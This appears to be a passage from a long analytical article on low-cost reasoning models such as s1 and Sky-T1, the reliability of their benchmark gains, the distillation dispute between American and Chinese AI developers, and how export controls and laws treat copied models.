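| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (student) | AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| | Math500 | 76.2 | 84.0 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 45.5 | 49.0 |
| o1-preview | AIME 2024 | 40.0 | 44.6 |
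| | Math500 | 81.4 | 85.5 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 75.2 | 73.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| | Math500 | 85.4 | 90.6 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 52.5 | 65.2 |

The s1 paper's table gives Sky-T1 a Math500 score of 82.4, lower than the 84.0 it lists for the same model before the $450 training. The apparent drop is almost certainly an artefact of taking the two scores from different sources. The 82.4 came from NovaSky, but the 84.0 did not. In NovaSky's own tests, the model scored 76.2 before training, so it gained about 6 points.

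The choice of baseline can also make a model look better. s1 scored 9 points higher on Math500 than the student model did in the s1 paper, but 17 points higher than the student did in NovaSky's results. In science, Sky-T1 beat its teacher, QwQ, by 4 points in NovaSky's table, but scored 8 points below the QwQ result in the s1 paper.

### Small models measured again

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues published the most thorough check, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, in April 2025. A model picks each token partly at random, and a number called the seed determines those picks. The researchers ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the seed, and AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 15 points. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the picks are, also moved scores by up to 15 points. Running one of the Open-RS models on different GPUs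 changed its score by up to 8 points, even when the researchers averaged over several seeds. s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1, scored 22.2 per cent with one testing program and 17.7 with another.

They then retested a larger group of models under one procedure, tuning the temperature for each model and averaging ten runs on AIME. Wang and colleagues had also retested several of the same models for the Tina paper, because the published scores came from different programs and settings. Their AIME scores are all whole numbers of questions, which suggests one attempt at each. The table compares the two sets of results, in percentages, with the standard deviation of a single run after the ± sign:

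| Model | AIME 2024, Tina paper | AIME 2024, ten runs | AIME 2025, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (starting model) | 23.3 | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| STILL-3 | 26.7 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| DeepScaleR | 36.7 | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 26.7 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 26.7 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 43.3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |

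Open-RS3 looks like the best of the group in a single attempt, but over ten attempts it is barely distinguishable from its starting model. According to Hochlehnert and colleagues, Dang and Ngo originally reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent for the Open-RS models on AIME and two other tests. The retest found no statistically significant gain for any of the three models.

DeepScaleR's developers titled their announcement "Surpassing O1-Preview with a 1.5B Model". In both retests, the model scored about 37 per cent on AIME 2024, below both o1-preview scores in the earlier table, but it clearly improved on its starting model.

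These results are also a reason to doubt the gains reported for Tina, whose best run was modelled on Open-RS2. On the five tests that both retests used, the starting model averages 43.1 per cent in the Tina paper and 47.6 per cent in Hochlehnert and colleagues' results. This 4.5-point difference is nearly as large as the average gain of Tina's checkpoints, about 5 points. The best checkpoint averaged 53.4 per cent on those five tests, so its lead would shrink from 10 points to 6 against the higher baseline. This calculation mixes two testing procedures, and the one that gave the starting model higher scores might have raised Tina's too. A fair comparison would require testing both models many times under the same procedure.

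Tina's smaller experiments show how misleading AIME scores can be on their own. In two runs with LoRA matrices of different rank, the best checkpoints scored 20.0 and 46.7 per cent on AIME 2024, a difference of eight questions. On AIME 2025 the order reversed, with scores of 30.0 and 20.0 per cent. Their averages over all six tests were within 2 points of each other.

### Which gains survived

Supervised fine-tuning came out of the retest much better than reinforcement learning. The models here all have 7 billion parameters, and the scores are again averages in per cent:

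| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct** | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| Fine-tuned: s1.1 | 19.0 | 21.0 | 80.8 |
| Fine-tuned: Bespoke-Stratos | 20.3 | 18.0 | 84.7 |
| Fine-tuned: OpenThinker | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| Reinforcement learning: SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 | 10.7 | 76.9 |
| Reinforcement learning: LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
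| Reinforcement learning: Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |

The fine-tuned models improved on both years of AIME. Fine-tuning on s1.1's 1,000 examples nearly tripled the student's score on the 2025 exam. This is good evidence for the s1 recipe, although the student was smaller than the one in the headlines and the traces came from R1 instead of Gemini. Muennighoff and colleagues also compared the original s1-32B with the same model before fine-tuning, taking the untrained model's most common answer from up to 64 attempts at each AIME question. The untrained model still scored lower.

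Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on Math500 by 12 to 15 points, but Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored higher still. The gains on AIME 2024 mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the older test. Leaked questions probably contributed, since the model's score before reinforcement learning was also less than half as high on AIME 2025 as on AIME 2024. However, one model trained by reinforcement learning, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, beat the instruction-tuned version of its base model on five of the six tests.

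The verdict was that further reinforcement learning brought no meaningful gain to models already trained on R1's traces, except DeepScaleR. That may be slightly harsh, because the ± figures apply to single runs, and an average of ten runs is about three times as precise. STILL-3's 6-point gain on AIME 2024 is therefore larger than variation between runs would easily explain, though it gained less than 2 points on AIME 2025.

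The distilled model and the one trained with reinforcement learning also improved in different ways. On AIME 2024, the distilled s1.1-7B scored 5.7 points higher than its starting model with one attempt per question and 13.5 points higher with ten. DeepScaleR, trained with reinforcement learning, scored 9.0 points higher than its starting model with one attempt but only 0.2 points higher with ten. This fits the Tsinghua study's finding that distillation widens the range of problems a model can solve, while reinforcement learning mostly makes it more reliable.

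The more reliable gains thus came from the method that needs a teacher model. They also depend on the student model having room to improve. *Skill-Aware Data Selection and Fine-Tuning for Data-Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) tried s1's selection method on Qwen3-4B, a later model that Alibaba had already trained to reason. It reports AIME 2024 scores of 57.9 and 60.7 per cent after training on 1,000 examples, compared with about 61 per cent before.

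### The dispute over starting scores

In May 2025 Chandak and colleagues criticized reinforcement learning papers only. (One of the three, Ameya Prabhu, also worked on *A Sober Look*, so the two critiques aren't fully independent.) They took seven papers that had spread widely on X and compared each paper's score for its starting model with Alibaba's official figure or the one in *A Sober Look*. Most of the papers reported such a low starting score that they couldn't tell how much the training had added. In several, even the trained model scored below the Alibaba or *Sober Look* figure for its starting model.

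*Spurious Rewards*, the paper that found large gains from coin-toss rewards, was one of the seven. Shao and colleagues had started Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4 per cent on Math500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3. The difference matters a great deal:

| Reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4 | Gain over 64.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Coin toss | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |

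The right-hand column also has a weakness, because it subtracts scores measured by different procedures. If the better procedure added 15 points to every model's score, the original gains would stand. Chandak and colleagues didn't retest the trained models, but they asked researchers to publish weights and individual answers so that others could. Their critique shows that the size of the gains is uncertain, but it doesn't show that the gains were false.

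*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team's follow-up to the original paper, reports that the results held across several prompts. It also reports that adding meaningless placeholder text to the question raised the untrained model's Math500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, and beat the prompt from *A Sober Look*. The follow-up defends the experiment but also supports the critics' broader point, since the placeholder text helped almost as much as training on random rewards, without any training. The version that Shao and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026 still gives the original gains.

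### Retests from 2026

Part of the dispute is whether training improves a model's answers or just teaches it to put them where the marking program looks. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) tested this by marking the same outputs twice. Many marking programs look first for an answer inside a particular box. If an untrained model writes "The correct answer is B" without the box, such a program may mark it wrong, while a trained model that boxes the same B gets the point.

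Lyu compared four 7-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning with their starting models on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points when existing programs marked the answers, but 4.0 points when a program accepted answers inside or outside a box. On Math500, both the starting and trained models already boxed nearly all their answers, so the format explained almost none of the gain.

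Some gains in mathematics may still come partly from learning the answer format. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics and found a gain of 13 points on Math500 under strict marking but only 3 under lenient marking. How much format contributes depends on whether the starting model already used the format that the marking program required.

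Length limits cause a similar problem, because an unfinished answer counts as wrong. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 models trained by reinforcement learning with the reasoning models they started from, using eight answers to each problem. At limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82 per cent of the change in scores came from changes in how often the models finished within the limit. On the problems where training had helped at the shorter limit, the trained models scored 68 per cent and the starting models scored 44 per cent. The starting models scored 80 per cent when given 64,000 tokens.

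Training also produced gains that extra length couldn't explain. In 16 of the 20 cases, the starting model already finished nearly all its answers within the limit used in training, and in all 16 the trained model was right more often when it finished. The 16 include STILL-3 but not Open-RS3, whose score on 300 physics problems changed by only 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Across all 20, the average gain on physics was between 4 and 5 points, and almost none of it came from problems that the starting model had failed on all eight attempts.

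Reinforcement learning therefore seems to improve these models, but usually by less than the error of a single pass through AIME. A team that reports one pass can easily miss a real gain of that size or claim one that doesn't exist.

### An old rival and a narrow set of tests

o1-preview was a convenient rival. OpenAI had released it in September 2024, and by the time Sky-T1 appeared four months later, the company had already announced o3. It was also weak in mathematics for its series. The s1 paper lists o1-mini, a smaller model from the same series, at 70.0 per cent on AIME 2024, which is 25 points above o1-preview and 13 above s1. Had the two teams chosen o1-mini as the model to match in mathematics, neither could have claimed success.

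The tests covered little of what people use such models for, leaving out long documents, research and open-ended writing. Sky-T1's comparison with o1-preview consisted of competition mathematics, short programming problems and one set of science questions. s1's included no programming problems, and TinyZero reported no results on standard tests. Only the final answers counted, so the quality of a model's explanation didn't affect its score.

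Skill in contest mathematics doesn't carry over evenly to related subjects. Yang found that five small reasoning models got 85 to 91 per cent of their finished Math500 answers right, but only 21 to 56 per cent of their physics answers. Solving a physics problem requires first deciding which principle applies, and if that choice is wrong, careful algebra won't correct it.

The standard tests have also become less informative. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found in *Rethinking RL Evaluation* that reinforcement learning on a benchmark's practice questions gave nearly the same score as cheating by training directly on the test questions, which leaves the benchmark little room to show further progress.

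Much smaller models have since passed all the 2025 scores in these comparisons. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (January 2026) reported a distilled model with 4 billion parameters, an eighth the size of s1, that averaged 88.5 per cent on AIME 2024 and 83.3 per cent on AIME 2025 over 64 answers per question. Its AIME 2024 score is 14 points above the full o1's and about twice o1-preview's. The leading models of late 2026 are far stronger still, and a model that only matched o1-preview would now be well behind models that anyone can download.

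## What the figures imply about how easily reasoning ability spreads

If a small team can build a reasoning model for $50, it seems to follow that companies spending billions of dollars have no lasting advantage, and that limits on AI chip sales can't stop others from catching up. In its article on s1, Gizmodo drew the first conclusion, calling language models "a commodity tool" and asking whether OpenAI was doomed if anyone could easily copy its models. It also reported the reply from OpenAI's defenders that they had always expected models to become commodities and thought the company would succeed through the products it built on them.

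Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later told Fast Company Middle East, "I do think the moat is shrinking." (A moat is an advantage that competitors can't easily overcome.) But Longpre gave a different reason, which was that open models trailed the best closed ones by only three to six months, partly because so much progress now comes from work done after a model's release.

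The political half of the argument concerns US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to China. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described distillation as a way around those controls in *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). It treated copying as a substitute for chips, but did not go so far as to call the controls useless.

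Few people have set out the whole argument, which needs four steps:

1. A small team can give a model reasoning ability for about $50.
2. Copiers will be able to match later advances just as cheaply, soon after a leading company makes them.
3. The leading company's spending therefore buys no lasting advantage.
4. Copying takes so few chips that limits on chips can't prevent it.

The first step is roughly true if the team already has a strong base model and reasoning traces from a teacher model, and if "reasoning ability" means s1's skill at contest mathematics. But it shows only that a known ability is cheap to copy. The later steps also require copiers to keep up as the best models improve, and someone to keep supplying new base models and teachers. Supplying those is cheap only if reasoning ability is cheap to create.

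### Copying a known ability

The evidence that reasoning ability can be copied cheaply has grown stronger since s1. For the Ring-Zero project, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 100,000 traces from their trillion-parameter model. The fine-tuned model scored 78.4 per cent, against 72.6 for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, which was trained on 800,000 examples. The test was apparently AIME 2024, since 72.6 is DeepSeek's published score on it. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 74.5 per cent, against 70.0 for DeepSeek's version.

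The newer teacher produced better students with an eighth of the examples. This comparison is less controlled than the one between s1 and s1.1, because the questions changed along with the teacher, but both results suggest that the choice of teacher affects how well the student performs.

Training the student would have been cheap. If the traces averaged 6,400 tokens, about what the teacher used on AIME problems that it and four rival models all solved, one pass over them would take:

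- 6 × 32 billion × 640 million = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations
- 1.2 × 10²⁰ ÷ 1.44 × 10¹⁸ = about 85 H100-hours, or $170 at $2 an hour

At $4 an hour each, renting the 320 H200s that trained the teacher costs $170 every eight minutes.

A copy also loses some of the original, and how much depends on the subject. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) sets R1's scores beside those of the Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from it, in per cent:

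| Model | Math500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 83.9 | 33.8 |

On mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter copy looks nearly as good as R1, but on science it scored almost a third lower. The smallest copy's science score was not much above the 25 per cent expected from guessing on a four-choice test. Gizmodo compared a distilled model to a JPEG, a compressed photograph that looks good but has lost detail.

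Estimates of how much computing distillation saves are similarly uneven. Epoch AI estimated that a model would need several times more pretraining to match the distilled models' scores on science questions, and at least hundreds of times more to match them on mathematics. The evidence for broad ability is thin. The Olmo 3 models beat other open models of their size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of that recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's small "mini" models, which Epoch takes to be distilled from larger ones, come close to the larger models in some comparisons. Human voters, for example, preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time. Epoch guesses that distillation cuts the computing needed several-fold when the copier wants the teacher's general ability, and by far more when it wants one narrow skill,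 as the 2025 projects did, which is partly why they were cheap.

### Creating the ability

After OpenAI announced o1, several other developers produced reasoning models within months, and Epoch AI had heard by word of mouth that Anthropic did so in about two weeks. Epoch estimates that training R1, including its base model, took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and its speculative guess for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵. If that guess is right, DeepSeek needed a tenth of the computing. Its final runs still cost several million dollars, more than 100,000 times the $50 quoted for s1.

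Some American officials and analysts dispute that DeepSeek worked without a teacher model. Mahmood, in written testimony to a House of Representatives committee in 2026, called R1 the product of the first highly publicised "distillation attack", meaning that DeepSeek had trained on an American model's output without permission. If so, R1's $5.86 million leaves out the cost of a teacher model, as s1's $50 does. But R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used no worked solutions, so copied traces could have helped it only if they were in V3's pretraining text.

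In a parallel case from biology, a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of seeing what DeepMind's similar program, AlphaFold 2, could do. The team had only a rough description of AlphaFold 2's design. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much computing to train, and that it scored 80.3 per cent on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2. The team avoided most of the work of discovery but still had to pay for the training.

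The cost of creating a model from nothing does fall, and one well-documented case shows how fast. In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, retrained a model to the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. Willison (2026) quotes the arithmetic for both runs. The original used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, and the new one used eight H100s for about three hours:

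- 2019: 32 × 168 hours × $8 = $43,008
- 2026: 8 × 3.04 hours × $3 = $73

The new model scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on CORE, a measure that combines 22 tests. The cost fell by a factor of almost 600 in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Unlike the costs of o1 and s1, these two are directly comparable, because both include pretraining and neither model started from a free base model.

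Karpathy's $73 still covers only the final training run. It doesn't include the experiments done for modded-nanogpt, an earlier public project in which programmers compete to train a small model quickly, though many of the improvements he relied on came from there. The ability it paid for was also seven years old. If the $4.8 million needed to replace Qwen2.5-32B fell at the same rate, it would take about ten years to reach Sky-T1's $450 and twelve and a half to reach $50. The rate for a much larger model could be quite different, but there is no sign that anyone can create a model like Qwen's for the price of fine-tuning it.

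### Keeping up with the frontier

Whether copiers can keep pace depends on how long copying takes as well as what it costs. Several groups have tried to measure the delay by comparing the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not clearly better. Open models lagged by an average of four months, compared with three months in an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025.

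Epoch's test for "not clearly better" allows for the margin of error in every score. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of those recalculations. Under a stricter test, in which the open model's score had to be higher outright, the delay rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. By the stricter test, it had caught up with GPT-5 (August 2025, 150.0) but not with Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025, 153.5).

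Other measurements cover different skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a study by the UK's AI Security Institute of hacking and computer security. Barry measured the same field for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models*, posted on the forum LessWrong, separated nine public benchmarks from eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Raschka used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

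| Source | What it measured | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, to October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Semafor, August 2026 | Computer security | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General index | 93 days |
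| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Open models lag further behind on private benchmarks, which suggests that their developers tailor them more closely to the public ones. Epoch AI warns that its figure may therefore be too low. Closed developers also sometimes hold back their strongest models, which would make the true gap wider.

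The delay also depends on when it is measured. In the table, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, is 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the delay grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. Measurements taken on release day therefore make open models look less far behind than they usually are.

By Raschka's count, R1 was 130 days behind when it was released on 20 January 2025. OpenAI had released o1-preview exactly 130 days earlier, on 12 September 2024. So even R1, the model that alarmed investors, had reached a level that OpenAI had been selling for four months. Nearly two years later, the delay is of the same order. On these measurements, open developers remain some months behind, neither catching up nor falling far behind.

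None of this shows that $50 projects can keep up. The companies behind the leading open models do their own pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. At the rates used above for Qwen, the final run alone would take about four million H100-hours and cost about $8 million. Small teams start from an open model, so they are as far behind as that model is, plus the time their own work takes.

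Epoch AI doubts that clever methods alone could take companies such as MiniMax and Z.ai to the front. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as those two combined. Poorer companies can invent better methods, but richer ones can afford more experiments and can read what the poorer ones publish. Copying a finished model also takes time. If a new training run lasts three months, the copier is at least three months late, even if it understands the original perfectly from the first day, and the leader can keep advancing during those months.

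Yet the delay is shorter than many people would expect given this difference in resources. Nathan Lambert, who helps build the Olmo models, puts it at a steady six months or so in his newsletter, Interconnects. He thinks talk of open models catching up is overblown, but he had expected them to fall further behind.

In May 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous computer-security skills. The strongest recent challenge to that estimate came ten weeks later, when Moonshot released a model that, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's best on important benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly measured skills other than computer security, so the release didn't refute his estimate. The later figures for computer security, 4 to 7 months and 6 to 7 months, are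 at or just below the bottom of his range.

Whether a lead of a few months is a lasting advantage depends on what the model is used for. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. A company selling AI for routine work therefore has little protection from a rival with an open model. A six-month lead may matter much more to a company that sells AI for the hardest work, or that fears what others could do with a dangerous skill. The leader has to keep spending to renew its lead, which supports part of the argument's third step.

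### The dispute over distillation in 2026

If the open developers' short delay depends on copying American models, American companies could lengthen it by preventing the copying. In 2026 they said this was happening on a large scale. On 12 February, OpenAI sent a memo to a US House committee accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in breach of its terms. Mahmood told Congress that Google and xAI had made similar accusations.

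The White House took up the complaint in a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, Kratsios warned that foreign companies could use distillation to release products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. The phrase "selected benchmarks" fits the cheap models, which did best on a few tests.

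The accusers also compete with the accused, and distillation is common among American companies as well. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* reports that Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Lambert argues there that the offence is abusing access to a service, and that calling it a distillation attack will discredit a technique that universities and small companies need.

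How much the copying helped is a separate question. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert assumed that each exchange held 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. With Anthropic's counts, that gives:

- Moonshot and MiniMax: 16.4 million exchanges, or 164 to 410 billion tokens
- DeepSeek: 150,000 exchanges, or 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens

Lambert thought the larger amount could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. For comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning set held 20 billion tokens. But he expected DeepSeek's share to have a negligible effect on its next large model.

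That judgement is striking given what similar or smaller amounts of data did for the cheap models of 2025. The data DeepSeek allegedly collected is close in size to the 4.3 billion tokens it used to turn several small Qwen models into reasoning models, and several hundred times larger than s1's training set. The comparison is rough because some of the exchanges had other purposes, such as grading answers. Still, an amount of data that greatly improves a small model may do little for one that can already reason, because a model gains less from copying as its ability approaches its teacher's.

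In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (June 2026), Beren argues against the idea that Chinese progress would stop or slow sharply without access to American models. Beren accepts that a stronger model's output gives a student model an efficient start in reasoning, especially when it comes early in training, but denies that it is the main source of Chinese companies' progress.

In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argued that distillation mostly helps before reinforcement learning, when the student model imitates examples. The piece responded to the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who had written that companies were distilling during reinforcement learning and that the practice was becoming more important. Most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the model's own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace.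 As developers spend more on this stage, distillation can supply a smaller share of the total training.

Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The teams behind the leading open datasets of reasoning traces have struggled to improve their results by switching to stronger teachers, and sometimes a smaller model works better. In s1.1 and Ring-Zero, the student did improve with a newer teacher, so a stronger teacher can help a great deal, but a team has to test whether it does.

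Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the disclosures of February 2026 showed China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". This is compatible with Beren's view, since neither claims that copying explains everything or nothing. Epoch AI similarly estimates that distillation will narrow a tenfold gap in computing by several times without closing it.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the sceptics' best example. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* describes it as the strongest open model yet released and ranks it third on a widely used index. The article argues that copying American models can have contributed only to a relatively small degree. The release dates support this for the newest American model, Claude Fable 5, which came out too late for Moonshot to have copied much from it. But they don't rule out copying from earlier versions of Claude,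 which Anthropic says Moonshot had used.

No one has published an experiment that trains a leading model twice, with and without a rival's output, which would settle how much distillation contributes at the frontier. Existing estimates are therefore expert judgement. Experts disagree, but even the sceptics accept that distillation works well for teaching a model a skill it lacks. Lambert's example is a physics benchmark on which American models were far ahead, where a first set of answers from a leading model would give a weaker one a starting point.

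### Why developers hide reasoning traces

A developer can make copying harder by showing customers the answer but not the reasoning trace. s1 depended on traces that Google displayed. Soon afterwards, Google stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning, probably because it feared distillation, according to Interconnects. Lambert says data without the reasoning would be very hard to train on.

When companies hide reasoning traces, users can no longer follow how the model reached its answer. Most companies offer a short summary instead. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, looked for a version of the traces that people could still read in detail but that would be less useful for training a student model.

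Their method uses a difference between human readers and models in training. When a student imitates a trace, it adjusts itself most at the tokens it found least likely. The size of the adjustment follows from a simple rule. For each token in the vocabulary, take the probability that the student gave it, subtract 1 if it is the token that actually comes next, and square the result. The sum of the squares measures the push on the model. With only two possible tokens:

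- The student gave the right token 90 per cent: 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02
- The student gave the right token 10 per cent: 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62

The second push is 81 times as large by this measure. Ding and colleagues found that words such as "Hmm" and "Wait" were among the tokens to which student models assigned low probability, so they had a large influence on training even though they carry almost no information for a human reader. The first step of the method removes these words. The second step moves each intermediate conclusion in front of the working that leads to it. A model that writes one token after another has trouble stating a conclusion it hasn't yet worked out, although people are used to reading a result before its proof.

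A small model with 1.5 billion parameters does the rewriting, which adds about 4 per cent to the computing needed to run a large teacher. In a small survey, with 31 participants and 124 comparisons, readers mostly judged the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals and clearly preferred them to summaries.

Rewriting the traces only partly prevented student models from learning from them. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 54.2 per cent on AIME 2024 after training on the original traces and 46.9 per cent after training on the rewritten ones. The difference is about two questions out of 30, close to what chance alone can produce on this test. The researchers also found losses with smaller students and in coding and science, which makes a real effect more likely. But the student trained on rewritten traces still learned a good deal, and on this one test it would have beaten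 o1-preview.

Hiding a model's reasoning traces completely may not stop others from copying its abilities. In *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026), a student model learned useful coding skills from a teacher's answers without seeing the teacher's own traces, though the results come from single training runs and the author offers a related service. Hiding traces probably makes copying slower and more expensive, but it can't protect open models such as R1, whose traces anyone can generate on their own machines.

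### What limits on chips can do

The argument's fourth step is right about fine-tuning. Once a strong open model exists, limits on chips can't prevent people from adapting it. Fine-tuning s1 took only half an hour on 16 H100s, which no export control could keep a determined buyer from renting, and PocketRL needed only one home graphics card.

Export controls on chips can affect who can build the next frontier model. Pretraining, experiments and large-scale reinforcement learning all need many chips for a long time, and so does serving millions of customers. Epoch AI considers computing power the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. It expects Chinese companies to have trouble narrowing the gap over the next two or three years because of export controls and the slow growth of domestic chip production. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American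 and Chinese AI may be widening.

Distillation weakens chip controls somewhat. A company that can't buy enough chips can pay for another company's model to generate its training data, in effect renting computing power it couldn't otherwise get. Lambert makes this point in Interconnects but, contrary to the argument's last step, concludes that restricting chips would have far more effect than restricting distillation, because fully preventing distillation seems almost impossible.

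Restrictions on copying could also backfire. In Interconnects, Lambert relays a suggestion from Kevin Xu, an investor and writer, that companies that rely on distillation may never learn the techniques needed to take the lead. Cutting them off might then give the United States a short-term gain but a stronger rival later. This is speculation, but it runs against an assumption on both sides that a company cut off from the model it copies would stop improving.

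The measured delay can't show how well the controls work, because nobody knows how long it would have been without them. Smuggling and rented cloud computing also reduce the controls' effect by an unknown amount. But the record of 2025 and 2026 does show that a $50 training run doesn't make chips irrelevant, since the base models, teacher models and open rivals in these accounts all came from organisations with large clusters.

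### How rules count a copied model

Lawmakers who use computing or cost to decide which models to regulate must choose how much of the earlier work to count, the same problem that arises with the headline prices. Counting only the last training run makes a copied model look trivial however capable it is, while counting everything behind it means counting the same pretraining again for each of thousands of small projects.

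The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The act's preamble says that this total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, so a developer can't leave out the computing it used to produce traces. But producing them takes little computing compared with training the teacher. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so for R1 to write DeepSeek's whole fine-tuning set would take:

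2 × 37 billion × 4.3 billion = 3.2 × 10²⁰ operations

That is about a ten-thousandth of what it took to pretrain V3, so a rule that counts the computing used to generate traces still leaves out nearly all the computing used to train the teacher.

As a rough test, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a team that modifies someone else's general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, a third is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The s1 run took seven GPU-hours, or roughly 10¹⁹ operations, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of that threshold. Under this test the s1 team would have had no provider's duties for the Qwen model, although its run nearly doubled the model's AIME score. The guidelines keep small projects out of the rules, but they do so by treating a change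 that takes little computing as minor.

New York's legislature addressed distillation in the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most advanced models. The bill it passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, as well as smaller models distilled from them at a computing cost above $5 million. The bill defined computing cost as the market price of the final training run, the same measure NovaSky used to arrive at $450.

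None of the cheap models would have come near the $5 million threshold. Even adding the $4.8 million replacement cost of Qwen2.5-32B would leave s1 just below it. R1 was also too small to count as a covered teacher, so a student that learned from R1 would not have been covered, whatever it cost. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The June wording therefore shows how a legislature can count distillation, but it is not a guide to what developers must do under the amended act.

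Distillation is also hard to define. The New York bill described it as a form of supervised learning in which a larger model or its output is used to train a smaller one. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that people now also use the word when a strong model judges a weaker one's attempts during reinforcement learning, which a definition limited to supervised learning could miss.

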